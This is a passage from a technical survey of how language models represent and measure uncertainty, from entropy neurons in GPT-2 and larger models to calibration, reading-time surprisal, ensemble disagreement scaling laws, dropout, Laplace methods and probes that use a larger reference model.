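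The tests can run on a small GPU because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after the last MLP. A researcher can run the model once, save the final hidden states and the last layer's activations, and then ablate each neuron by subtracting a vector from the saved hidden states, without rerunning the earlier layers.

### Which larger models have entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and describe the results as consistent overall. Every model had some last-layer neurons that wrote mainly into directions to which its unembedding gives almost no weight. LayerNorm's share of these neurons' effect varied, from about 80% in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B to only about 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

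The difference depends on model family rather than size. LLaMA2 7B, though far larger, resembles GPT-2 small more closely than Pythia-410M does. A researcher who had checked the GPT-2 result only on Pythia might have wrongly concluded that the effect fades as models grow.

The type of normalisation doesn't explain it either. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, but that also divides by the overall size of the hidden state, which is all the mechanism requires. Dropout may be part of the answer. When researchers compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, the unembedding of the version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so, and therefore a more distinct set of ignored directions. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, so entropy neurons may be unusually easy to find in it. However, the comparison covered only the unembedding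 and did not test whether the neurons themselves were stronger.

The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B also behaved like neuron 2378. Resetting its high activations made the model more confident, which lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised it on wrong ones. This is good evidence that the mechanism transfers, although the measurements of how much of the effect depends on LayerNorm in LLaMA2 7B used only 30 sequences of 256 tokens.

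Evidence from newer models is weaker. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and kept the ten with the most even effect on the logits. These ten were mostly the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, so the paper concludes that they don't explain why instruction training changes a model's confidence. But this procedure returns ten neurons from any model, whether or not they regulate anything, and the reported comparison uses only the weights, without ablations. A neuron with the same weights in both versions could also activate to different degrees. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has candidate entropy neurons, but showing that they adjust confidence still requires ablating them. None of these studies covers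 a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Token frequency neurons

A model that gets no useful information from the context should predict each token in proportion to how common it is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar tendency in Pythia-410M, whose predictions were closer to the token frequencies in its training data when their entropy was higher.

They then looked for neurons that adjust this distance. They built a vector whose entry for each token is the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average log frequency. The entries are positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so adding a positive multiple of the vector to the logits favours common tokens. To test a neuron, they ablated it and then restored the logits' original component along this vector. If this undid much of the change in loss, the neuron had affected the loss largely by moving the logits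 along the vector, and they called it a token frequency neuron.

Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons change the logits directly, and by different amounts for different tokens. When one such neuron in the last layer of Pythia-410M is more active, the prediction moves closer to the token frequencies, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This makes sense if the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. On repeated text, ablating the same neuron raised the entropy, which means the neuron was increasing confidence there instead of lowering it. A label like "lowers confidence" may therefore be accurate for a neuron on average but wrong for some kinds of text.

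GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B also contain token frequency neurons. Token frequency accounts for up to about 60% of these neurons' effect, though the frequencies for GPT-2 are estimates from a public imitation of its training data, because OpenAI never released the original. In Pythia-1B, these neurons moved the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect. There is much less evidence that the findings on token frequency neurons carry over to larger models than there is for entropy neurons, because no test went above 1 billion parameters. The relative effects of the two kinds also already differ between GPT-2 and Pythia.

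### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act only by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor is fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned between changes. Fine-tuning took 300 steps (about 157 million tokens) and 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small, and 26 GPU-hours for the largest model.

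The models lost little accuracy. On a filtered collection of text, the loss was 0.09 nats above the best comparison model for GPT-2 small and 0.03 for the largest GPT-2. But every model became overconfident. In GPT-2 medium the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

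The researchers then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium. This changed the original model's loss, with one of the three having the largest effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons still stood out by their weights, but ablating them had no effect. This confirms the mechanism in a different way from the fixed-divisor test, because this model had a constant divisor and had adapted to it. However, ablation also had a much weaker effect in a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm, so fine-tuning caused some of the drop in these neurons' effect.

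The experiment does not show that the neurons had been preventing all of the overconfidence, and Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that. They suggest that the attention heads and MLPs in earlier layers, which now receive inputs of more variable size, also handle uncertainty less well.

Removing LayerNorm made the largest GPT-2 severely overconfident on a few inputs. Its average loss on unfiltered text was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase, with the loss on single tokens reaching 5 million. These sequences contained unusual characters or character combinations, such as page-break characters, that were missing from the fine-tuning text. LayerNorm limits how large the logits can become by bringing every hidden state to the same spread, but dividing by a constant sets no such limit. The median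 loss was almost unchanged, so reporting only medians would have hidden the problem.

The version accepted at ICLR 2026, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, is more cautious about scale. The first version's abstract concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The new one says only that these models don't need it for comparable performance after training. The narrower claim is sensible because the experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters.

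The modified models are also useful for research on GPT-2 small. In the original model, direct logit attribution's estimates of attention heads' direct effects were off by about half the average effect size. In the version without LayerNorm, the estimates match the direct effects exactly, because nothing after the last layer rescales the output. However, the modified model's confidence differs from the original's, which matters when using it to study uncertainty.

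### Next-token calibration at different sizes

Base models of very different sizes are well calibrated when they predict the next token of human text. One way to check this uses a link between loss and entropy. Suppose a model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% on many occasions. If "yes" comes next 70% of the time, the average loss is

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61

which is exactly the entropy of the prediction. If "yes" comes only half the time, the average loss rises to 0.78 while the entropy stays at 0.61. For a calibrated model, average loss and average entropy must therefore be equal. The reverse doesn't hold, because overconfidence on some tokens can cancel underconfidence on others.

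A stricter test is to recalibrate the model, adjusting its probabilities to fit observed frequencies, and measure how much the loss falls on new text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* did this for 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. The loss fell by less than 0.34%, or about 0.01 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats, so there was almost no miscalibration to correct.

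GPT-2 was not in that study, but it is also well calibrated. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) measured a calibration error of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.019 for GPT-2 medium on short English passages. The error was 0.07 for BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion parameters. This doesn't prove that the larger model is worse, because the study estimated word probabilities from 1,000 samples per context for GPT-2 and only 40 for BLOOM. The most frequent word in a small sample tends to look more probable than it is, which makes a model appear overconfident. ChatGPT's error was 0.45, which fits other evidence that later training can harm calibration.

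A researcher who finds that GPT-2 small is well calibrated on ordinary text can expect the same of a larger base model, but can't tell from calibration alone which model predicts better.

### When the model reads its own text

The results change when a model continues from its own output, because each small error becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average entropy per token while generating text with its average loss per token on human text. The two would match if the model's text were as predictable as human text under the model's own probabilities.

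One study tested base models from four families, from Pythia-410M up to Qwen2.5-72B, on Wikipedia articles, stories and code. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy was well above the loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. High entropy of this kind goes with incoherent text.

Cao and colleagues offer a simple theory of why scale helps so little. Suppose that a model goes off course when it generates a token it saw only once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. After m training tokens, the chance of generating a token seen only once is then proportional to

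m^(1/α − 1)

When α is 1, the exponent is zero and more data doesn't help, because new rare words keep appearing. When α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3 and the problem shrinks steadily as data grows. The researchers measured α for each kind of text and fitted a similar exponent to the real models, with parameter count as the measure of scale.

| Kind of text | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 |
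|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A 7B model is about 56 times the size of GPT-2 small. If the exponent of −0.13 held over that range, the larger model's error on ordinary text would still be 59% of the smaller one's. On code, with an exponent of −0.35, it would be 24%. The researchers acknowledge that the theory leaves out almost everything about how a language model works and that three kinds of text are too few to confirm it. But the measurements alone show that entropy drifts in larger models too. GPT-2 small is a reasonable model for studying this drift on stories or articles, but a poor one for predicting what happens on code.

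A GPT-2 study that measures entropy on human text and one that measures it on generated text can reach opposite conclusions about calibration and both be right, so it would be a mistake to combine the two kinds of result.

### Confidence from every layer

Calibration concerns averages, and is separate from whether the model's top probability is higher when its prediction is right than when it is wrong. In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) tried to use the model's earlier layers to tell right predictions from wrong ones better than this probability does. The project uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state after each layer, as if the model had stopped there.

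Rathi recorded how the correct next token ranked at each layer, for every token in a set of sentences. The uncertainty score combines how steadily the token's rank improved, how early it entered the top 100, and how many layers it spent in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.815 at separating correct from incorrect predictions, compared with 0.778 for the ordinary softmax probability. These figures appear to be for Qwen3-0.6B alone.

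The comparison is unfair to softmax because Rathi's score tracks the rank of the correct token, which is known only once the text continues, while the softmax probability is available beforehand. The score also partly reveals whether the prediction is right, since a prediction is right exactly when the correct token ranks first at the last layer. Even with this advantage, the score did much worse than softmax on predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 (AUROC 0.601 against 0.837). A usable version would have to track the token the model favours.

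Rathi tracked the rank of the correct token across layers for different parts of speech in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 small. In Qwen3-0.6B, the rank stopped changing at layer 22 of 28 on average for conjunctions, but only at the last layer for proper nouns. After matching layers by relative depth, Rathi found similar patterns in GPT-2 small, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across 11 parts of speech. The match was closest for conjunctions, at 0.997, and weaker for verbs, at 0.80. Two models below 1 billion parameters aren't enough evidence for Rathi's conclusion that this is a general property of transformers. The experiment would be easy to repeat on a 7B model because the logit lens requires no training.

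### Matching the variety of human guesses

A model can be calibrated against the text that comes next and still differ from people in what it expects. Ilia and Aziz used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in short English passages. They compared the spread of people's guesses with the spread of words sampled from each model, using the total variation distance:

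distance = ½ × sum over all words of |human share − model share|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. If people guess "kitchen" 50%, "garden" 30% and "house" 20% of the time, and a model gives "kitchen" 20%, "garden" 30% and "room" 50%, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.5.

| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
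|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on similar passages | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT, sampled 40 times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 words | 0.82 |

Two groups of people differ by 0.42, partly because each group is small, so the realistic target for a model is 0.42 rather than zero. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2 small's distributions with human ones before it matched people as closely as a second group of people did. The model did worst where people's guesses varied most, and much better where the context left little choice, as in the middle of a fixed phrase.

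BLOOM is 1,400 times the size of GPT-2 small but was only slightly closer to matching human variety. Small samples inflate this kind of distance, so BLOOM's true figure may be somewhat lower than 0.61, but it is unlikely to approach the human figure. The failure to match human variety therefore seems to extend to larger models, or at least to the one very large base model in the study.

This is less clearly a failure of the models. People's guesses are not a calibrated forecast of the text. When Ilia and Aziz treated the share of people who chose the most popular word as a probability, it had a calibration error of 0.14 against the word the author wrote, seven times that of GPT-2 small. They take this as proof that ordinary calibration error is the wrong measure where several answers are acceptable. Another reading is that a language model learns to predict what authors write, which differs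 from what readers guess on the spot, so even a perfect model would not match the human guesses.

### Reading times: a result that gets worse with size

The same difference between models and readers appears in research on reading, where GPT-2 small predicts reading times better than much larger models do. Psychologists have long known that people read unexpected words more slowly. They measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For a word that spans several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals.

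Earlier studies had found that better language models give surprisals that fit reading times better. In 2022, Oh and colleagues noticed the opposite in the four GPT-2 models, where the smallest fitted best and the largest worst, but this was a side analysis that they did not test for statistical significance. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) then tested 17 models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters: the four GPT-2 sizes, five from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family.

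The researchers used two sets of reading data. In one, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. In the other, an eye tracker followed 10 people reading 67 newspaper editorials. For each set, they first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

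In all three families and on both datasets, the smallest model gave the greatest improvement, and each larger model gave less than the one before. The trend was statistically significant in every combination of family and dataset except GPT-2 on the stories (p = 0.07), where the trend line was fitted to only four models. The larger families therefore provide the more convincing evidence.

Oh and Schuler traced the effect to nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model assigns "Presley" a probability near 1, so the surprisal is close to zero, but people still take time to read the name. For the groups of words that drove the effect, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits (a factor of four in probability) between the smallest and largest models. For words such as "can" and "must", the difference was less than 1 bit.

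This also causes errors on words that the larger model predicts no better than the smaller one. Suppose people spend an extra 80 milliseconds reading a noun and 30 reading a conjunction. If a small model gives them surprisals of 8 and 3 bits, a rate of 10 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. Now suppose a larger model gives 5 and 2.5 bits. The best single rate is then about 15 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 76 milliseconds for the noun (too low) and 38 for the conjunction (too high). Oh and Schuler found errors in both directions.

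Later work has looked for the cause in training data. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models of a modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and worse after that. Oh concludes that the amount of training data is mainly responsible. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 15 billion tokens, so even GPT-2 small was probably trained past the point of best fit. Other work points to rare words, which larger models learn to predict far better than people can.

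*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that larger models predict reading times less well because they have memorised the test passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same effect in brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the best predictors of reading time are models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences. It also reports that adding word and word-pair frequencies to the analysis helps more as the language model improves, which suggests that better models capture less of something simple that affects readers.

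The effect may not hold for all large models or all kinds of reading. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, notes that the relation between surprisal and reading effort may depend on the kind of text, and calls for tests on more varied material. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) argues that the mismatch is in larger models' final output, not in their internal layers.

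Smaller models don't always fit reading times better, either. OPT-125M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, but it predicts text better and also fits reading times better. When Oh and Schuler applied their method to the much smaller models from one earlier study, those generally fitted worse than the 17 they had tested. The fit therefore improves up to some point as models get larger and then declines, and the earlier studies and the GPT-2 result may come from opposite sides of that peak. For a psychologist who needs surprisals, GPT-2 small is a better choice than a 66B model, but its fit to human reading times is weak evidence of how well a larger model's surprisals will fit them.

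## Epistemic uncertainty: ensembles and larger reference models

Surprisal and entropy show how unpredictable a text is for one model, but not whether a better model could predict it more accurately. To find out, researchers compare the model with others. Some train several models of the same size and measure how much their predictions differ, while others use a much larger model to approximate the true next-token probabilities.

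### Splitting the loss in two

Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in some context, and q the model's predicted probabilities. Averaged over many contexts,

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the true probabilities, is the irreducible, or aleatoric, part of the loss. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. A better model could shrink it, so researchers call it the reducible loss.

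In a calibrated model, all of the reducible loss is epistemic. The average loss of such a model equals its average entropy, so

average entropy = irreducible loss + information in the context that the prediction misses

A miscalibrated model's reducible loss also includes calibration error, but base models have so little of it on human text that it hardly matters here.

Suppose a model is given two invented prompts, "She tossed the coin and it came up" and "Lieutenant Harris served in the". It gives heads and tails 50% each for the first, and Army and Navy 50% each for the second, so the entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. The true probabilities for the coin are also 50%, so all of this uncertainty is irreducible. Harris served in the Army, so the true probability of "Army" is 1, H(p) is zero, and the divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. All of the uncertainty about Harris is therefore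 reducible.

The two predictions contain the same numbers, so no calculation on them alone could distinguish these cases. Recalibration doesn't help either, because the model is already calibrated if half of the officers for whom it makes this prediction served in the Army.

### What an ensemble can detect

Suppose a researcher trains the model twice with different seeds. On the coin, both versions give 50% to each side. On Harris, one version gives the Army 90% and the other gives it 10%.

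To pool the predictions, the researcher averages the log-probabilities of each token and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is geometric pooling, and here it gives 50% to each answer. The losses of the two versions are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204, and the pool's loss is 0.693. The spread is the difference:

1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511

With geometric pooling, the spread in a given context doesn't depend on which token comes next, so the researcher can compute it without knowing the right answer. It also splits the reducible loss exactly:

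average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the pool

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, the spread, and an invisible part, the pool's remaining reducible loss. For Harris, the visible part is 0.511 and the invisible part is 0.693. If both versions had given 50%, the spread would be zero, all of the uncertainty would be invisible, and the ensemble's output for Harris would match its output for the coin. Models with the same architecture and training data share many gaps, so a low spread is weak evidence that there is nothing left to learn.

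A more common measure of disagreement is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual members. For Harris, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. BALD and spread showed similar trends with model size.

Small ensembles understate disagreement, so the researchers multiply the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models. The factor is 2 for two models and 1.25 for five. The five GPT-2 small models from Stanford are a ready-made ensemble. A small GPU can run them one after another and keep a running total of the log-probabilities, so it only needs to hold one model's weights at a time.

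### How disagreement changes with size

The study measured spread in 72 ensembles of public models and in 35 sets of small character-level models that the researchers trained themselves. In some ensembles, the models differ only in their seed. Others pair similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about the same size, so their disagreement also reflects differences in training. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, which most of the models could not have seen in training.

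The table shows how much of the reducible loss was visible in three model families with several seeds at each size. DataDecide and Delphi are openly released, and the DataDecide models here were trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web text.

| Family | Smallest size | Size nearest to GPT-2 small | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8.1% (14M) | 10.6% (162M) | 11.7% (405M) |
| DataDecide C4 | 5.3% (7M) | 9.7% (191M) | 11.8% (1.28B) |
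| Delphi | 9.3% (447M) | none near it | 14.4% (9.7B) |

An ensemble of GPT-2-sized models therefore probably detects only about a tenth of what a better model could learn. Ensembles of larger models detect a somewhat larger share, although their members disagree less in total.

Both parts of the reducible loss fall roughly as power laws in the number of parameters, N:

spread = c × N^(−γ)

invisible error = A × N^(−α)

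For DataDecide C4, γ is 0.162 and α is 0.240. Going from 124 million parameters to 1 billion multiplies the parameter count N by 8.06, so the spread falls to 8.06^(−0.162), or 71%, of its value at 124M, and the invisible error falls to 8.06^(−0.240), or 61%. If 10 units of a 124M model's reducible loss are visible and 90 are invisible, a 1B model has about 7.1 visible units and 54.5 invisible ones, so the visible share rises from 10% to 11.6%. Over this range, ensembles of smaller models miss a slightly larger share of their epistemic uncertainty than ensembles of larger models do.

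The slow fall in spread seems to come from hard tokens. Tokens were grouped by their entropy under one fixed model, so each group contained the same tokens at every model size. As Pythia models grew, disagreement shrank quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones.

Two other results make these experiments easier to run on a small GPU. Spread changed little once the model had more than about 16 tokens of context, so short passages are enough to measure it. In the character-level models, it also changed little beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. If that holds for GPT-2 small, an ensemble trained on only about 3 GB of text, or roughly 700 million tokens, would show nearly the same spread as one trained for much longer. It may not hold, because the character-level models read one byte at a time and had a separate learning-rate schedule for each amount of training.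 Comparing spread at two training lengths would test this before a researcher relies on it.

The kind of text matters more. Spread could be several times higher on folk tunes, chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics than on web text. It still fell with size, but often at a different rate.

An ensemble can predict better than a single model because pooling its members' predictions reduces the loss by exactly the spread. A pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a slightly lower loss than a single 759M model trained on the same amount of text. But the pair only tied with a 598M model trained on more text with the same total computation as the pair. Most of the ensembles did worse than a single larger model, so training one larger model is usually better if the only goal is better predictions.

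### How much depends on the irreducible loss

The spread can be measured directly, but nobody knows the irreducible loss of English text. The best estimate, based on how loss levels off as models grow, is 0.317 nats per byte (about 1.5 nats per Pythia token), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any tested model achieved on this text.

The visible share is the spread divided by the average loss above this floor, so it depends on the floor. The table below applies four floors to the same DataDecide C4 measurements.

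| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Visible share at 191M | Visible share at 1.28B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.260 | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.317 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 0.334 | 9.7% | 11.8% |

For this family, the fitted share stops rising with size if the true floor is about 0.20 nats per byte, and falls with size if the floor is lower. The floor can't be zero in practice, because a good enough model could then predict every word. A floor slightly below 0.20 is harder to rule out, because the estimated range assumes that the power laws have the right form. The claim that larger ensembles detect a larger share is therefore less certain than the claim that spread falls slowly, which doesn't require an estimate of the floor.

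The study also gives two spread exponents for Pythia: 0.138, fitted to five sizes from 14 to 405 million parameters, and 0.200, fitted without the 14M and 31M models. With so few sizes, dropping two raises the exponent by almost half. Between 124 million and 1 billion parameters, the spread would fall to 75% of its starting value with the lower exponent and to 66% with the higher one. Pythia's invisible error would fall further, to 55%, so the main conclusion holds with either exponent. But the largest Pythia model in either fit has 405 million parameters, so these figures for 1 billion are extrapolations.

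### Sharing part of the training

Training ten models from scratch takes a lot of compute, even at GPT-2's size. A common shortcut is late branching, which means training one model partway, copying it, and finishing the training of each copy separately.

To test the shortcut, the researchers branched character-level models at four points in training. Each copy saw the same remaining text in a different order. They then compared its disagreement with the original against the disagreement between two fully separate models. If b/T is the fraction of training that the models share, the fitted law is

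share of spread lost = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first half of training among the models loses 63% of the spread, and sharing just the first tenth loses 31%. For ten models, sharing the first half saves only 45% of the computation, since they need 5.5 times the computation of one model instead of 10 times.

The largest character-level model, with 170 million parameters, retained 38% of the spread when it branched 62.5% of the way through training, somewhat more than the law's prediction of about 31%. This difference could be chance, because the experiment used one original and one separate reference model per size. The law also fails when the models share all of their training, because it predicts that 14% of the spread remains even though identical models cannot disagree.

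Separate training runs with different random starting weights can use the same data order, because also varying the order increased the spread by only about 4% on average.

The researchers also tried to recover the lost spread by rewarding a branched copy for disagreeing with the original. At full strength, the reward more than doubled the spread but made the copies less accurate. The increase in their average loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the extra disagreement came mostly from the copies becoming less accurate.

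A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) ensemble uses even fewer computing resources. It adds several sets of small matrices to one frozen base model, so it takes little more memory than a single model. In the same experiments, pairs of LoRA models had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint, and only 9% to 18% of the spread between separate models. The LoRA runs also used different optimizer settings, so the small matrices may not explain the whole drop.

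*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* also cites Mühlematter and colleagues, who found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles trained for classification. They compared those ensembles with models fine-tuned from a shared base, so the results don't conflict. A LoRA ensemble may be a good way to measure uncertainty about a new task, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, but it is a poor way to find out what GPT-2 failed to learn in its original training, because every member has the same gaps.

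### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs no extra training. Dropout is normally off when a model makes predictions. A researcher who leaves it on can run the same text 20 times, get 20 slightly different predictions, and compute their spread as if they came from 20 models. The method needs the memory of one model and the time of 20 forward passes.

Monte Carlo dropout suits GPT-2 small because OpenAI trained the model with 10% dropout, so it already works with random parts missing. Many newer models were trained without dropout. Turning it on in one of them introduces a disturbance that was absent from training, so the variation between runs may reflect damage to the model instead of gaps in its knowledge. A good result on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on a current 7B model.

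Even in GPT-2, the amount of disagreement between runs depends on the dropout rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% would normally increase disagreement without changing what the model has learned. The disagreement scores may still be useful for ranking contexts from less to more uncertain, but their absolute values mean little. All the runs also start from the same trained weights, so they share any gaps left by training.

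### Laplace and variational methods

The Laplace approximation also starts from one finished model and estimates how far the weights could move before the training loss rose noticeably. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes a version that uses a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over possible weights, centred on the trained weights. The distribution's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. With only one weight, a curvature of 4 would give a variance of 1/4, while a curvature of 0.01 would give a variance of 100. The researcher draws random sets of weights from this distribution and measures how much the predictions vary.

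A language model's full Hessian is far too large to store. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take 62 million GB in 32-bit precision. Even the Hessian for the last layer alone, the unembedding with its 38.6 million weights, would take about 6 million GB. Researchers therefore have to approximate it further, for example by keeping only the diagonal, which takes 0.15 GB for the unembedding. Using only the last layer has another problem in GPT-2, because the unembedding is also the input embedding table. Changing only the output copy gives a model that GPT-2's training could never have produced.

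*Laplace Redux* (2021) found that Laplace methods matched other approximations, usually with much less computation, and that treating only some weights as uncertain can improve a pretrained transformer's uncertainty estimates. Laplace methods can still require a lot of computation and memory for language models. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a method by Yang and colleagues that applies the approximation only to LoRA weights. Even with this restriction, the Hessian was too large to compute in full. The approximate version still used a lot of memory, and it needs a backward pass through the model at prediction time.

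A probe is small enough for the exact calculation. A logistic regression on GPT-2 small's hidden states has 769 weights, so its Hessian has about 590,000 entries and fits in a few megabytes. But this measures uncertainty about the probe's weights, not about what the language model has learned. A more elaborate Bayesian probe may not be worth the effort. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) fitted Bayesian linear models between the layers of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used them to predict whether the models' multiple-choice answers were right. The best version never beat a simpler probe on the raw hidden states by more than 0.001 AUROC.

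Variational methods learn a distribution during training rather than adding one afterwards. For example, a network might learn an average and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of values to train. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) instead replaces a transformer's ordinary feed-forward units with variational ones. Getting this kind of uncertainty from the released GPT-2 small requires further training.

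Another approach, the epistemic neural network or epinet, adds a small network that takes a random number as an extra input. If the prediction varies a lot with that number, the epistemic uncertainty is high. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had mostly tested epinets on simple classification tasks with models of up to 100 million parameters, and had limited success elsewhere. GPT-2 small is close to that size, so success with it would be weak evidence about larger models.

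The ensemble study did not test dropout, Laplace or variational methods. Its results on late branching are indirect evidence that methods based on a single trained model will miss much of the disagreement between separately trained models.

### A larger model as the reference

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model, rather than an ensemble, to label the smaller model's uncertainty. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may spread its probability over several words, but a larger one should put most of it on "Sweden". After "Vänern is", both should spread their probability widely, because many continuations are reasonable.

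They ran LLaMA 7B and a larger LLaMA model, with 30 or 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model can be confident about a passage simply from having memorised it. They kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to four to eight equally likely options. If the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's entropy, they labelled the uncertainty as "aleatoric-like". They left out the cases in between.

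Without the narrow entropy band, a probe could do well just by reading off how uncertain the small model was, because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. The data were also balanced so that each preceding token appeared equally often under both labels. Otherwise the probe could have learned, for example, that almost any word can follow a full stop.

A linear probe then predicted the label from the small model's hidden states, without access to the large model. The table gives the probe's AUROC after training on Wikipedia alone.

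| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | Question-and-answer forums | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The baselines did much worse. On Wikipedia, the small model's entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.54 for both LLaMA pairs and 0.59 for Pythia. Using its entropy after its final layer was retrained to imitate the large model raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.75 for Pythia. A probe that read only the initial embedding of the latest token scored 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B, so that token alone was a weak predictor.

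These results show that a model's hidden states can contain information about its uncertainty that its entropy does not. But some of that information may be shallow. In Pythia-1.4B, even a probe on the first layer did fairly well, and the researchers treat its score as a rough limit on what simple cues in the text can achieve. The drop on code also depends on the layer. For Pythia, a probe on the final layer scored 0.75 on code, compared with 0.67 for the middle layer used in the table.

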